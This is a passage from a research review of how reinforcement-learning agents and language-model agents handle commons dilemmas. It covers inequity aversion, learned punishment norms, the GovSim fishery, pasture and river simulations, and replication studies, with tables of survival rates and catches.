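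The theory behind this result is weaker than the one for guilt, because it assumes that fines fall mainly on defectors. Hughes and colleagues give two reasons to expect this. Agents may avoid an agent that fines them by moving in ways that also spare the apples, and agents that fine may leave each other alone for fear of retaliation. *Other-regarding preferences and altruistic punishment* (2009) gives some separate support for the link between envy and punishment. In its evolutionary model, envy alone was enough for costly punishment to emerge in a population that began without punishers.

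In Guo and colleagues' language-agent games, the beam sent its target back to a starting point and froze it for 12 steps, but imposed no fine. When five different models played together, one cooperative agent kept the river clean enough for the group, though this lowered its own score. The same model could not save the orchard, because the other four took whatever it left, and it soon stopped holding back. A lone cooperator can provide a public good by cleaning, but it cannot protect a commons through restraint alone and has to influence the others. The fining beam gave the envious agent in Harvest a way to do so.

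### Delaying the fairness signal

Hughes and colleagues delayed the fairness reward to find out why it worked. The benefit disappeared for both guilt in Cleanup and envy in Harvest.

They read this as evidence that inequity aversion helps with temporal credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier action caused a later reward. They say it acts as an "early warning system". A selfish agent has to connect an apple eaten now with a bare patch hundreds of steps later. Guilt lowers the greedy agent's reward within a few steps. Envy does so indirectly, by prompting another agent to fine it at about the time of the offence.

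The delay experiment shows that timing is essential and that an overall preference for equality is not enough. It is less clear that the selfish agents failed mainly because consequences were slow. A late penalty is misleading because it arrives when the agent may be doing something quite different, and this could spoil learning even in a game with no long-term consequences. Solving credit assignment would also not remove the conflict of interest, because a selfish agent that understood perfectly how the river works could still prefer to let others clean it.

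### Later tests

Other researchers have had mixed results with inequity aversion. Wei and colleagues compared it with selfish learning in pairs of agents. In a version of Cleanup where the cleaning beam failed half the time, inequity-averse agents earned a combined 0.14 per step, against 0.12 for selfish agents. They shared the apples more equally but did about the same amount of cleaning. In Harvest, they earned 0.43 against the selfish agents' 0.49, though that comparison used only one random seed. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) reports that inequity-averse agents failed to learn effectively in a four-agent Cleanup, and attributes this to their heavy reliance on individual rewards.

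Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, rebuilt the 2018 agents with PPO and let them see the whole map. In Cleanup, a strong guilt weight made the five agents stop eating altogether. Not eating keeps an agent from getting ahead of the others, and it fits the calculation above, in which the guilt penalty for an extra apple can exceed the apple's reward. Mohamed and colleagues had to use a weaker penalty. In a seven-agent version of Harvest with the same fines, the agents either almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another, and the group's average return was −1,935. If nobody had eaten anything, that would equal about 38 successful fines per episode.

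These studies changed the learning algorithm, the group size or the map, so none is an exact replication, but together they suggest that the 2018 results depend heavily on the settings. The failure in Harvest seems the least surprising, since a group full of envious agents that can fine each other 50 points can easily destroy more reward than it saves.

Mohamed and colleagues also point to a flaw in judging agents by the rewards they have already earned. An agent that has just eaten looks far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though apples are about to grow for the cleaner. Hughes and colleagues had themselves listed this reliance on past rewards as a limitation. Using predictions instead has had mixed results. When Wang and colleagues based the comparison on expected rewards, training became less stable and usually gave worse results. Mohamed and colleagues found that adding a forecast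 made inequity aversion work well in Cleanup, where each agent did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples. When agents could see only the area around them, the same forecast made cooperation collapse.

### How far the reward designed the cooperation

The reward in the 2018 experiments has no term for waste, rivers or restraint. Agents had to learn that cleaning reduced their guilt penalties and fining reduced their envy penalties, and nobody assigned the two cleaners their job. In this sense, the behaviour was learned. The failures support this, because a reward that directly specified cooperation would have worked in both games.

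The researchers, however, designed this motive. A guilty agent loses reward when others go without apples, so part of the benefit of cleaning now goes to the cleaner. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that inequity aversion changes the payoffs the agents effectively face. Their agents were therefore playing a different game, in which cooperation was often the better choice for the individual, rather than solving the original dilemma as selfish players.

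Hughes and colleagues made several other choices that also helped. They searched over values of α and β and reported those that worked best. They also chose how many agents in each group would have the preference, and they list this mix as another setting that must be chosen appropriately. Finally, they let every agent see how well the others were doing, though this may matter less than it appears to. Mohamed and colleagues hid the other agents' rewards and had each agent estimate them by predicting, in effect, what it would have earned in the other's place. The agents still cooperated in Cleanup, although they needed the others' observations and actions during training.

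Wang and colleagues tested whether the preference could arise without a designer. They replaced the fixed formula with a small neural network that turned all the players' recent rewards into an extra reward, and let its weights evolve in a population of 50 agents. When each agent had its own network, selection for high individual returns tended to make the networks selfish. Randomly drawn groups of these agents did no better than the baseline in Cleanup and only moderately better in Harvest.

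Two changes produced cooperation. The first grouped agents so that recent cooperators played with one another. The second gave all five players the same reward network and selected networks by the group's total return, which matched the hand-made fairness reward. Both changed the rules of selection rather than the reward, so cooperative agents no longer had to compete on equal terms with the free-riders who exploited them. The evolved networks also differed between the games. The Cleanup network was simpler and mainly rewarded agents when others received rewards, while the Harvest network combined two opposing terms.

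## Reinforcement learners that learn whom to punish

The envious agents in Harvest fined whoever was ahead of them, even an agent that had harvested carefully. In two later simulations, agents learned to punish according to a norm that classed conduct as approved or disapproved. The designers fixed the norm in the first, while in the second it emerged from the group's own punishments. In both, groups did better with a norm, but the designers also rewarded agents for enforcing it.

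### A taboo on poisonous berries

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022), eight agents at a time spend 1,000 steps on a grid collecting berries of many colours. Each berry earns 4 points. Because berries grow back readily, agents don't compete for them, and the game is not a commons. But pink berries are poisonous. A hundred steps after eating one, an agent starts to earn only 1 point per berry. The agent can't see that it is poisoned, and by then it has eaten many other berries that could be the cause.

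Agents can also fire a punishing beam, which takes 20 points from the user and 35 from the target. An agent that eats a taboo berry becomes marked, changing colour to the other agents but not to itself. An agent that hits a marked agent receives 35 points, for a net gain of 15, and the mark disappears. The group still loses 20 points each time. Agents see only their immediate surroundings and get no report of punishments elsewhere, so they have to learn what a mark means from their own rewards.

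Köster and colleagues compared three conditions. One had no taboos, another had a taboo only on the poisonous berry, and the last also had a taboo on a harmless berry. They call the taboo on the harmless berry a "silly rule".

Agents never learned to avoid the poison without a taboo. When there was one, they soon spent less time poisoned, and after early learning the group earned more than it did without rules, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment. For a while, groups with the silly rule earned the most. The researchers divided training into ten periods, and in the fourth, fifth and sixth these groups earned significantly more than groups with only the useful taboo, although the difference in the sixth was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

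### Why a rule against something harmless helped

Untrained agents fire at random, which loses them points. An agent gains 15 points for hitting a marked target and loses 20 for hitting an unmarked one, so firing raises its score on average only when more than four in seven of the targets it hits are marked. The agents first learned to stop hitting unmarked neighbours. They then got better at spotting, chasing and hitting marked ones, and only after that did they eat fewer taboo berries.

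Enforcement had to come first because a taboo berry still earns 4 points. Ignoring the poison, eating one loses points on average only if the chance of a 35-point punishment is above about 11%. A learner also connects a punishment with its cause more easily if the punishment comes quickly and reliably.

A second taboo produces more marked agents early in training, which gives every agent more practice at punishing. Chasing a marked agent takes the same skill whichever berry it ate, so practice on the silly rule also improves enforcement of the useful one. Agents still have to learn to recognise and avoid each forbidden colour separately. But once the group punishes well, an agent that eats a pink berry is soon punished and learns to leave pink berries alone. Groups with the silly rule ate more taboo berries than groups with a single taboo at first, as expected with two kinds to avoid, but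 later ate fewer in total.

To check what individual agents had learned, Köster and colleagues switched off learning and put each agent in an empty room with one berry or one other agent. Agents trained with the silly rule were quicker to punish a marked agent and more reluctant to eat a pink berry. Across the 15 populations trained with only the useful taboo, more punishment early in training was associated with less poisoning later (a correlation of −0.79). The correlation was weaker with the silly rule (−0.39) and could have been due to chance. The comparison between conditions is good evidence that the extra rule helped. The explanation that it helped by giving agents practice is plausible but rests partly on correlations.

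*Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2021), an earlier manuscript of the study, reports that the silly rule kept helping agents avoid poison but made the group richer only in the middle of training. It suggests that the continuing burden of maintaining a useless rule may have cancelled the gain, or that agents may have become too cautious in their movements.

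### A norm learned from the group's own punishments

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions in decentralized multi-agent settings*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) did not specify what their agents should punish. They used two games in which agents must do some work and agree on which work to do.

In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents eat berries of three colours and can replant any patch in another colour. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so the group does best by planting a single colour. Half the agents get double reward from red berries and half from green, and all of them would rather eat than plant. The other game is a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution. Apples grow faster the more one kind outweighs the other, and not at all if agents clean both equally.

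An agent takes on the colour of its most recent planting or cleaning, and eating turns it grey, so grey agents are usually free-riders. Agents can therefore see something of each other's past conduct, which users of the time-out beam in the 2017 apple field could not. Here, a first hit from the beam freezes the target for 25 steps and marks it. A second hit while the mark lasts removes the target for 25 steps and deducts 10 points from it. The user receives no direct penalty but loses time it could have spent eating.

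Every agent receives a record of each time one agent had another in range, including what the potential punisher saw and whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval, and not firing counts as approval.

Each agent uses this record to train its own classifier, a neural network that estimates the probability Ψ(c) that the group would punish the agent seen in scene c. The error for a scene is −log Ψ(c) if the observer fired and −log(1 − Ψ(c)) if it did not. With natural logarithms, an estimate of 0.9 gives an error of about 0.11 in the first case and 2.30 in the second. Because punishments are rare, Vinitsky and colleagues average the two kinds of error separately and give them equal weight. A score above 0.5 therefore means that a scene is more typical of punishment than of restraint, even if most agents would not fire.

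The classifier's verdict goes into the network that chooses the agent's moves, and it also determines an extra reward:

- +α if the agent fires and Ψ(c) is at least 0.5
- −β if the agent fires and Ψ(c) is below 0.5
- 0 if the agent does not fire

In the main experiments β was twice α, so punishing against the group's pattern cost twice as much as punishing with it earned.

The extra reward depends only on how an agent uses the beam, not on planting or cleaning. The classifier affects that work indirectly, through the other agents. They have learned from the same record, so they tend to fire at an agent that does what the group disapproves of, and that agent learns to avoid being hit.

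Vinitsky and colleagues compared these groups with groups that used the same learning algorithm without the classifier's influence, in 20 training runs of the berry game and 10 of the cleaning game. With the classifier, the leading berry colour covered more than half the field on average, and agents concentrated on one kind of pollution. Total reward, which subtracts the penalties from punishment and excludes the extra reward for punishing, was higher in both games. Agents with the classifier fired about as often as the comparison groups in the berry game and more often in the cleaning game, so the gain must have come from how they used the beam, not from firing less.

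Chance partly determined which norm emerged. If agents happened to plant blue berries early on and punish those who did not, the classifiers learned that pattern and the group could settle on blue, which no agent preferred. Agents that learned only from punishments they saw themselves did better than the comparison groups but worse than agents with the full public record. The main experiments froze the classifier after 50 million steps. When it kept learning, total reward rose sharply and then fell, possibly because the classifier gets no new examples of a behavior once agents stop doing it, and so stops predicting the group's disapproval. The researchers could not establish whether this was the cause.

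### Reputation instead of punishment

McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, gave agents in five-player Cleanup a concern for how their cleaning compared with the group average. An agent lost reward for cleaning less than average, and about a fifteenth as much for cleaning more than average by the same amount. When agents could identify one another, and so knew who had cleaned, they cleaned more and earned more than when they were largely anonymous. They also took turns in the river rather than dividing it into territories, and groups that relied more on turn-taking earned more. Reputation did not replace punishment entirely, because agents could still fine one another. Each fine took 4 points from the agent that imposed it and 40 from its target. The researchers built the concern for reputation into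 the reward, so the agents did not have to discover it.

### Who paid for enforcement

The table compares what the punisher loses by a successful hit with its reason to fire in four of the reinforcement-learning designs, to show how much opportunity each design left for second-order free-riding.

| Study | Cost to the punisher | Reason to fire |
|---|---|---|
| Perolat and colleagues | Time | An apple the rival would have eaten |
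| Hughes and colleagues, envious agents | 1 point and time | Less envy |
| Köster and colleagues | 20 points and time | 35 points if the target is marked |
| Vinitsky and colleagues | Time | Extra reward for punishing with the group, and sometimes food |

In the poisonous-berry game, the designers set the reward for punishing a marked neighbour 15 points higher than what the punisher loses, so agents have a reason to punish before others do. In an earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement and compliance behaviors*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) describe this punishment as voluntary. No rule forces an agent to fire, but they also say that its decision depends partly on the reward. In the 2022 paper, Köster and colleagues say that the reward could represent either an inner motive or an outside payment. They compare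 this with medieval Iceland, where people could take an outlaw's property without repercussions.

The game is also a poor test of free-riding because the poison harms only the agent that eats it. An agent that breaks the useful taboo gains nothing at the group's expense, and punishment may leave it better off by teaching it to avoid pink berries.

Vinitsky and colleagues come closer, since their agents have work they can shirk. An agent that never punishes forgoes the extra reward but suffers no penalty, so second-order free-riding is possible but unattractive. In the berry game, comparison groups without this reward fired about as often, because hitting a rival can also free up food, but they were less likely to settle on one colour. The reward therefore seems to have mattered mainly for whom agents punished. The researchers justify it by assuming that people, too, have an inner motive to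 disapprove of what their group disapproves of. This may be a fair model of people, but it assumes the willingness to enforce that theories of second-order free-riding try to explain.

So neither study shows that reinforcement learners will punish others at a loss to themselves without an added reward for doing so. A more direct test would keep the marks in the poisonous-berry game but remove the 35-point payment, or put agents with no extra reward for punishing into a group whose other members have one. In the first test, agents would lose 20 points each time they punished, and self-interested learners would probably stop, as they quickly stopped hitting unmarked agents.

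*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) does not use sanctions. Its agents infer the group's rules by watching experienced members and then comply. This shows how agents can learn what a norm requires, but does not explain why a self-interested agent would follow it.

### Whether learners need an added mechanism

Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023) summarise earlier research in *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* by saying that groups of reinforcement learners cannot avoid a tragedy of the commons without "some auxiliary mechanism for guarding against exploiters". Their examples are learning to punish, for which they cite the 2017 apple-field simulation, and reputation.

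Vinitsky and colleagues write that learners who share no information usually fail to resolve social dilemmas "unless special environmental circumstances prevail". Agents often exhausted the apple field when they could not tag one another, and selfish learners did badly in five-player Harvest. But in Danassis and colleagues' fishery, a group of four sustained the stock with no signal, sanction or change to their rewards.

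The examples also need qualifying. Tagging was a move that the agents in the apple field already had, so it was hardly an added mechanism. *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which Hamon and colleagues cite, concludes that a reputation mechanism alone is not enough to steer agents towards cooperation, though it can work in combination with intrinsic rewards. Some successful mechanisms, such as the common signal in the fishery and guilt in Cleanup, do not guard against exploiters.

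Hamon and colleagues' own simulation produced some restraint without sanctions, but its agents evolved through mutation and reproduction rather than learning from rewards. Of 50 evolved agents tested alone, nine were less greedy when food was plentiful, staying near it while it spread. The population collapsed in three of the five simulation runs.

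## Language agents managing a fishery, a pasture and a river

Language agents can read how a resource regrows before they take anything, whereas the reinforcement learners in the apple field could learn only from experience that the apples might run out. Many language agents have destroyed the resource anyway. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) put groups of five language agents in charge of a fishery, a pasture and a river in their GovSim simulation. Most of the models they tested used up the resource almost at once. Some newer models have kept the fishery going for a full simulated year. It is still unclear whether the early collapses came from a conflict of interest or from a failure to look ahead.

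### Twelve months on a lake

In the fishery, the lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, each of the five agents privately chooses a catch of 0 to 100 tons, and the simulation removes all the catches at once. If the agents ask for more than the lake holds, the simulation hands out the fish at random, one ton at a time, until none are left. A simulated mayor then announces what everyone caught, and the agents discuss it in a group chat. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. A run lasts twelve months unless the stock falls below 5 tons first, which counts as collapse.

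The other two scenarios use the same arithmetic with different stories. In the pasture, shepherds decide how many flocks to graze on up to 100 hectares of grass, and each flock eats one hectare. On the river, factory owners decide how many pallets of widgets to make, and each pallet pollutes 1% of the water.

In the fishery prompt, each agent is a fisherman who earns 1,000 dollars per ton and wants to optimise his long-term income. The rules mention no final month, so the agents have no obvious reason to strip the lake at the end. The rules also include an example in which five fishermen take 30 tons from a lake of 90 and the stock recovers to 100. This example shows restraint, although Piatti and colleagues tried not to encourage either greed or cooperation. Between harvests, the agents write notes on what to remember and what they have inferred, and these notes go into their later prompts.

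Because the remaining fish double, a group can take half the stock without reducing it. If h(t) is the stock at the start of month t, the sustainability threshold is

f(t) = max{x : 2(h(t) − x) ≥ h(t)} = h(t)/2

With a full lake, this is 50 tons, or 10 per agent. The table shows what happens if all five agents ask for the same amount every month.

| Monthly catch per agent | Stock at the start of each month | Outcome | Total per agent |
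|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100 throughout | Lasts the year | 96 |
| 10 | 100 throughout | Lasts the year | 120 |
| 11 | 100, 90, 70, 30 | Empty in month four | 39 |
| 12 | 100, 80, 40 | Empty in month three | 32 |
| 20 | 100 | Empty in month one | 20 |

Taking two tons too many each month ends up costing each agent 88 tons over the year.

Piatti and colleagues report the survival time in months, the survival rate (the share of runs that last all twelve months) and the gain (the average total catch per agent). A survival time of 1 with a gain of 20 means the group took everything in the first month. Efficiency is the group's catch as a share of 600 tons, the yield of twelve sustainable harvests from a full lake. Over-usage is the share of individual catches above the sustainable level.

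### The scores of 2024

The main comparison covered 13 models, with five runs in each scenario. Eight never lasted the year, and their average survival times ranged from 1.0 to 1.8 months. The other five had the following survival rates.

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | River | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 40% | 53.3% |
| Claude-3 Opus | 60% | 80% | 0% | 46.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 100% | 0% | 20% | 40.0% |
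| Qwen-110B | 40% | 0% | 20% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |

GPT-4o did best, surviving in 8 of its 15 runs and lasting 9.3 months on average. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the 2024 scores are weak evidence of what current models would do.

Results differed between the scenarios, even though a reinforcement learner that saw only the numbers would face the same game in all three. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because agents have to think about only one quantity, fish, while the others involve two, such as sheep and grass. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Claude-3 Opus did better in the pasture than in the fishery. With only five runs per scenario, small differences could be due to chance, but chance probably doesn't explain why GPT-4-turbo succeeded in all five fishery runs and none of the pasture runs.

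Some groups that survived used less of the resource than they sustainably could have. In the fishery, GPT-4o agents gained only 71 tons each out of a possible 120, while GPT-4-turbo agents gained 109. In one conversation, the agents had caught 49 tons in total and the lake was about to refill completely. One agent proposed limiting the whole group to 40 tons a month, which would have left 10 tons of sustainable catch in the water each month.

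The fishery in this game can collapse immediately even if the agents aren't very greedy. Five agents choosing random catches between 0 and 100 tons would request a combined 250 tons on average and have less than a 1% chance of getting through the first month. A GovSim agent can strip the lake by naming one large number, so unlike the untrained agents in the apple field, it needs no practice before it can overharvest.

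### A dilemma or a lack of foresight

Piatti and colleagues suggest that most models failed because they could not simulate the long-term effects of greedy actions on the group. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), a later study with a similar game, repeats this explanation. But an agent that predicts those effects perfectly may still have an incentive to overfish.

Suppose four agents each take 10 tons from a full lake and the fifth takes 20. The stock drops to 40 tons and doubles to 80, so the group can take only 30 tons the next month, or 6 each, if the lake is to fill up again. The greedy agent gains 10 tons in the first month and loses 4 in the second, while the others each lose 4. Each extra ton the greedy agent takes leaves the lake two tons short a month later, but it bears only a fifth of that loss, or 0.4 tons. An agent fishing alone would bear the whole loss, so taking the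 extra fish would be a mistake even if it were selfish.

An agent gains from overfishing here only if the others don't retaliate by overfishing too. But if it expects them to ask for all the fish in the lake, it has no reason to hold back, because its restraint would save nothing. A group of far-sighted but distrustful agents could therefore empty the lake in the first month, just as a careless group would.

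Piatti and colleagues tested the models' understanding of each scenario with four tests of 150 problems each. In one, the models predicted next month's stock. In two others, they calculated the largest catch per agent that would keep the stock at its present level. They were told that everyone catches the same amount in one of these tests and had to assume it in the other. In the fourth, "sustainable action", the models chose how much to take, and an answer counted as correct if it was no higher than the sustainability threshold, presumably meaning one agent's share of it. The table gives some of the results for the fishery.

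| Model | Finds the limit, told that catches are equal | Finds the limit, not told | Chooses a sustainable catch | Months survived in the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 100% | 53% | 12.0 |
| Claude-3 Opus | 98% | 71% | 35% | 9.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 94% | 66% | 45% | 6.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 61% | 1% | 1% | 1.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 100% | 76% | 4% | 1.0 |

Llama-3-70B found the sustainable limit in every problem when told that catches were equal, but it rarely chose a catch within that limit, and its groups emptied the lake in the first month. On the river, Claude-3 Opus found the limit in at least 99% of problems but chose a sustainable amount in only 10%. Both models could calculate the limit, so they either did not calculate it unprompted or calculated it and exceeded it anyway.

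In the sustainable-action test, Piatti and colleagues describe the model's choice as made "in isolation", meaning that the model has no conversation or history with other agents. But the prompt still mentions four other fishermen who will take fish from the same lake. A model that chooses 20 tons may have failed to think ahead, or it may expect the others to take the rest. The test could distinguish between these explanations if it put one agent alone on the resource.

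Across models, scores on this test account for 92% of the variation in survival time, more than scores on any of the other three tests. But models face almost the same question in the test as in the first month of the game, so the result shows only that models which overfish when asked once also overfish in a group, not why they do.

A better control would give one language agent the lake to itself, much as Perolat and colleagues tested a single reinforcement learner, which learned to harvest sustainably. If that agent overfished, the cause would clearly be poor foresight. It would also help to work out what selfish but competent agents would do, since GovSim's efficiency score compares groups only with the best possible outcome. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) does this for language agents that share an energy resource, comparing their behaviour with that of a planner acting for the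 whole group and that of non-cooperative users who give the future more or less weight.

### A greedy newcomer

Piatti and colleagues also tested whether a cooperative group could withstand a selfish member. Four GPT-4o agents managed the resource for three months, and then a fifth joined without knowing what had happened before. According to its prompt, the newcomer wanted to make money, did not care whether any fish remained and was willing to break the rules.

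The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the average survival time from 9.3 to 6.6 months. Equality, on a scale where 100 means equal catches, fell from 94.4 to 71.7. All five fishery runs still lasted the year. The drop in the survival rate came entirely from the pasture, where the number of surviving runs fell from one to zero, and the river, where it fell from two to zero.

Unlike the default prompt, the residents' instructions also described each resident as a local who cared about the village and its people. This probably made the residents more cooperative, so the newcomer may have done more damage than a comparison with the default runs suggests.

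In one fishery simulation, the newcomer caught 40 of the month's 80 tons. Another agent expressed concern and asked it to consider adjusting its strategy. The newcomer replied that it had been too aggressive and was open to a more balanced approach. The residents could only try to persuade the newcomer because they could not fine or exclude it.

Persuasion may have worked partly because of how developers train language models, since a model trained to be helpful might give way to a polite request even when its role is to be ruthless. The greedy agents in Duque and colleagues' apple field had fixed policies, so other agents could not persuade them. The fishery runs therefore show that a group of language agents can absorb a newcomer who is open to persuasion, but not that the group could stop one that ignores its requests.

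### What talking changed

For the four models with survival rates above 10%, Piatti and colleagues ran the game again without the group chat. The share of excessive catches, which they call over-usage, was about 21 percentage points higher on average. They report the increase as 22%, or 21% in their introduction, but their detailed results show that the difference is in percentage points.

Talk had a much less clear effect on survival than on overuse. Groups without talk lasted about a month less on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the fishery, GPT-4o groups lasted all twelve months either way, although the share of excessive catches rose from 0.4% to 32% without talk. On the river, their survival time fell from 9.2 months with talk to 2.4 without it. Qwen-110B groups lasted longer in the fishery without talk, at 10.2 months compared with 6.6.

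Most of what the agents said was about the catch. GPT-4-turbo classified 54% of their remarks as negotiation, 45% as sharing information and 1% as relational, a category that covers both making excuses and punishing others. The classification is rough, since a researcher agreed with it on only 72 of 100 remarks.

In GovSim, agents first talk after the first harvest, so conversation could not help the many groups that took everything in month one. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) adapts the GovSim fishery and gives agents a round of conversation before they can catch anything. Groups may survive longer under those rules simply because they had the chance to agree on a limit before the first harvest.

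### Asking what would happen if everyone did it

The most effective change that Piatti and colleagues made was to add one sentence to each agent's memory, saying that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount (10 tons for a full lake). The sentence was based on universalization, which means judging an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it. Psychologists have found that people use universalization in social dilemmas.

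With this line, groups survived about four months longer on average, and each agent gained about 29 more units of the resource. GPT-4o groups survived in all 15 runs. Claude-3 Haiku groups went from one month to twelve in the fishery. Llama-3-70B groups did the same in the fishery and on the river, but still collapsed in the first month in the pasture.

The experiment changes two things at once: it prompts agents to imagine everyone acting alike, and it gives them the sustainability threshold, updated as the stock changes. An agent can ignore the moral question and use the threshold. The threshold also gives the group an obvious figure to agree on, which could help even agents that had already worked it out.

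Silverio and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, separated the effect of the numerical instruction from that of universalization. They confirmed that the line improves results, but concluded that the gain comes mainly from the numerical instruction. Prompts with explicit numbers consistently did better than abstract ethical ones. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, tested universalization at different levels of abstraction, along with the "veil of ignorance", which means choosing rules without knowing one's own position. Older models benefited greatly from explicit limits, while newer ones coped better when the limits were only implied.

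These results also weaken a parallel with reinforcement learning. *Kant-Q* cites the GovSim experiment as evidence that universalization helps language agents, as it helps the learners in its own simplified fishery. But the universalization line in GovSim gives the agents the sustainable catch, which the learners in *Kant-Q* never receive. Each learner finds the best common catch from its own rewards, updating its estimates only after a step in which all the agents happened to choose the same action.

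### Repeating the experiment

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery simulation with three runs per set-up and added newer models. They also built a version with a harmful resource, in which trash builds up in a shared house and agents have to spend time and effort removing it. The table gives the average survival time in months.

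| Model | Fishery | Fishery with the universalization line | Trash |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 7.7 | 12 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 6.7 | 8 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.3 | 2.3 | 0 |

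In the default fishery, the models that Piatti and colleagues had tested succeeded or failed as before. Of the newer models, DeepSeek-V3 caught 119.4 tons per agent, almost the maximum, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake at once. With the universalization line, GPT-4o-mini caught the full 120 tons per agent, which suggests that it had failed more because it lacked the sustainable limit than because it was unwilling to cooperate.

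The survival times seem more reliable than the other measures. Llama-3-70B's groups emptied the lake within two months in both the original fishery and the replication, but 39% of its catches counted as excessive in the original and 100% in the replication. Curvo and colleagues also list an average gain of 30 tons for Llama-2-7B with a survival time of one month, although a lake of 100 tons can supply only 20 tons per agent in that time.

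In the trash version, eight of the eleven models survived every run, compared with three in the fishery. Curvo and colleagues suggest that this is due to loss aversion, with agents trying harder to avoid losses than to achieve gains. Agents also discussed taking turns removing the trash, which never came up in the fishery. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned this from how people share household chores.

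A simpler explanation may be that the models tend to name large numbers in both games. This would deplete the fishery, where the temptation is to take too much, but clean the house, where the temptation is to remove too little trash. Curvo and colleagues did not test for this, so the trash result is weak evidence that the models became more cooperative.

In further runs, Curvo and colleagues mixed models within one group. A single GPT-4o-mini among four DeepSeek-V3 agents overfished in the first month but then cut its catch, and the fish stock lasted the year in every run. Groups with two GPT-4o-mini agents lasted 6.3 months on average, and those with three collapsed in the first month. The other models could persuade the overfishers to cut back only if enough fish remained after the first harvest. Groups of four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini lasted only 3.7 months on average.

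In one of these conversations, a DeepSeek-V3 agent proposed that each agent catch 10 tons. The GPT-4o-mini agent, which had caught 20, agreed to 10 if everyone else did the same. This resembles the conditional cooperation that Fischbacher and Gächter found in people. But the proposal also gave GPT-4o-mini the sustainable number, as the universalization line had, so the model may again have benefited from being given the answer to a calculation.

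Translating the fishery prompts into Japanese made little difference to survival. DeepSeek-V3 still lasted twelve months and GPT-4o eleven, while GPT-4o-mini again lasted one. Curvo and colleagues had thought Japanese might encourage cooperation because of the culture's emphasis on the group, but they found no sign of this. DeepSeek-V3's gain fell from 119 to 86 tons, so the language may have affected how fully the agents used the lake.

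The original study's claim that only the largest models succeed has not held up. Silverio and colleagues found that several recent small models do better than it implies, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which has about 14 billion parameters and reached a sustainable equilibrium. It is a reasoning model, trained to write out many intermediate steps before it answers. Van Erven and colleagues found that reasoning models generally outperform general-purpose models of similar size in GovSim, though they need more computation. This could be because they plan better or because they are more likely to calculate the threshold without being asked.

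### Newer models and altered rules

Surviving the year in the default fishery is no longer a hard test for strong models. The pasture and the river were harder in 2024, but Curvo and colleagues did not repeat them. Their fishery scores therefore cannot be compared with GPT-4o's 53.3%, which is an average over all three scenarios.

Later studies have often changed the rules or the scoring. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses groups of three as well as five, with models such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3-32B, and combines GovSim's measures into a single weighted score. *Theory of Scene* (2026) removes the group chat and the universalization line but shows each agent what the others harvested in earlier rounds. *Social Priors* (2026) keeps the five agents and the chat but switches off the models' built-in reasoning, and in some runs replaces one of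 the five agents with a model given extra prosocial or antisocial training. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* gives one agent the right to take everything left in the pool. Any of these changes alone could affect survival, so a higher score in one of these studies does not necessarily mean the model is more cooperative.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) makes perhaps the most relevant change for the study of sanctions by letting its five agents, which manage a fishery, write their own laws and vote on them. The laws can penalise excessive catches, move resources between agents or remove an agent from the group. When fish were abundant, all five agents survived 22.5 percentage points more often under self-government.

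The advantage disappeared when the lake could not feed all five agents. Without stored resources, the group had to reduce its needs or let someone starve. Agents proposed laws that would have saved the group, including some that removed members, but voted them down. The language agents refused to use this power, although the reinforcement learners had restored the apple field by using a similar one to remove one another.

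## Language agents and reinforcement learners in the same game

GovSim and the apple field differ in many ways, so a difference in outcome could come from the agents or from the game. Several studies have narrowed the possible explanations by putting language agents into games designed for reinforcement learners. In the apple games, language agents mostly stripped the trees, as selfish learners had. In a climate-investment game, they spent far more on the public good than the learners did. However, none of these studies changes only the agent, because a language model needs a text description of the game and usually a set of ready-made moves, and both can alter the dilemma.

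### The apple field in words

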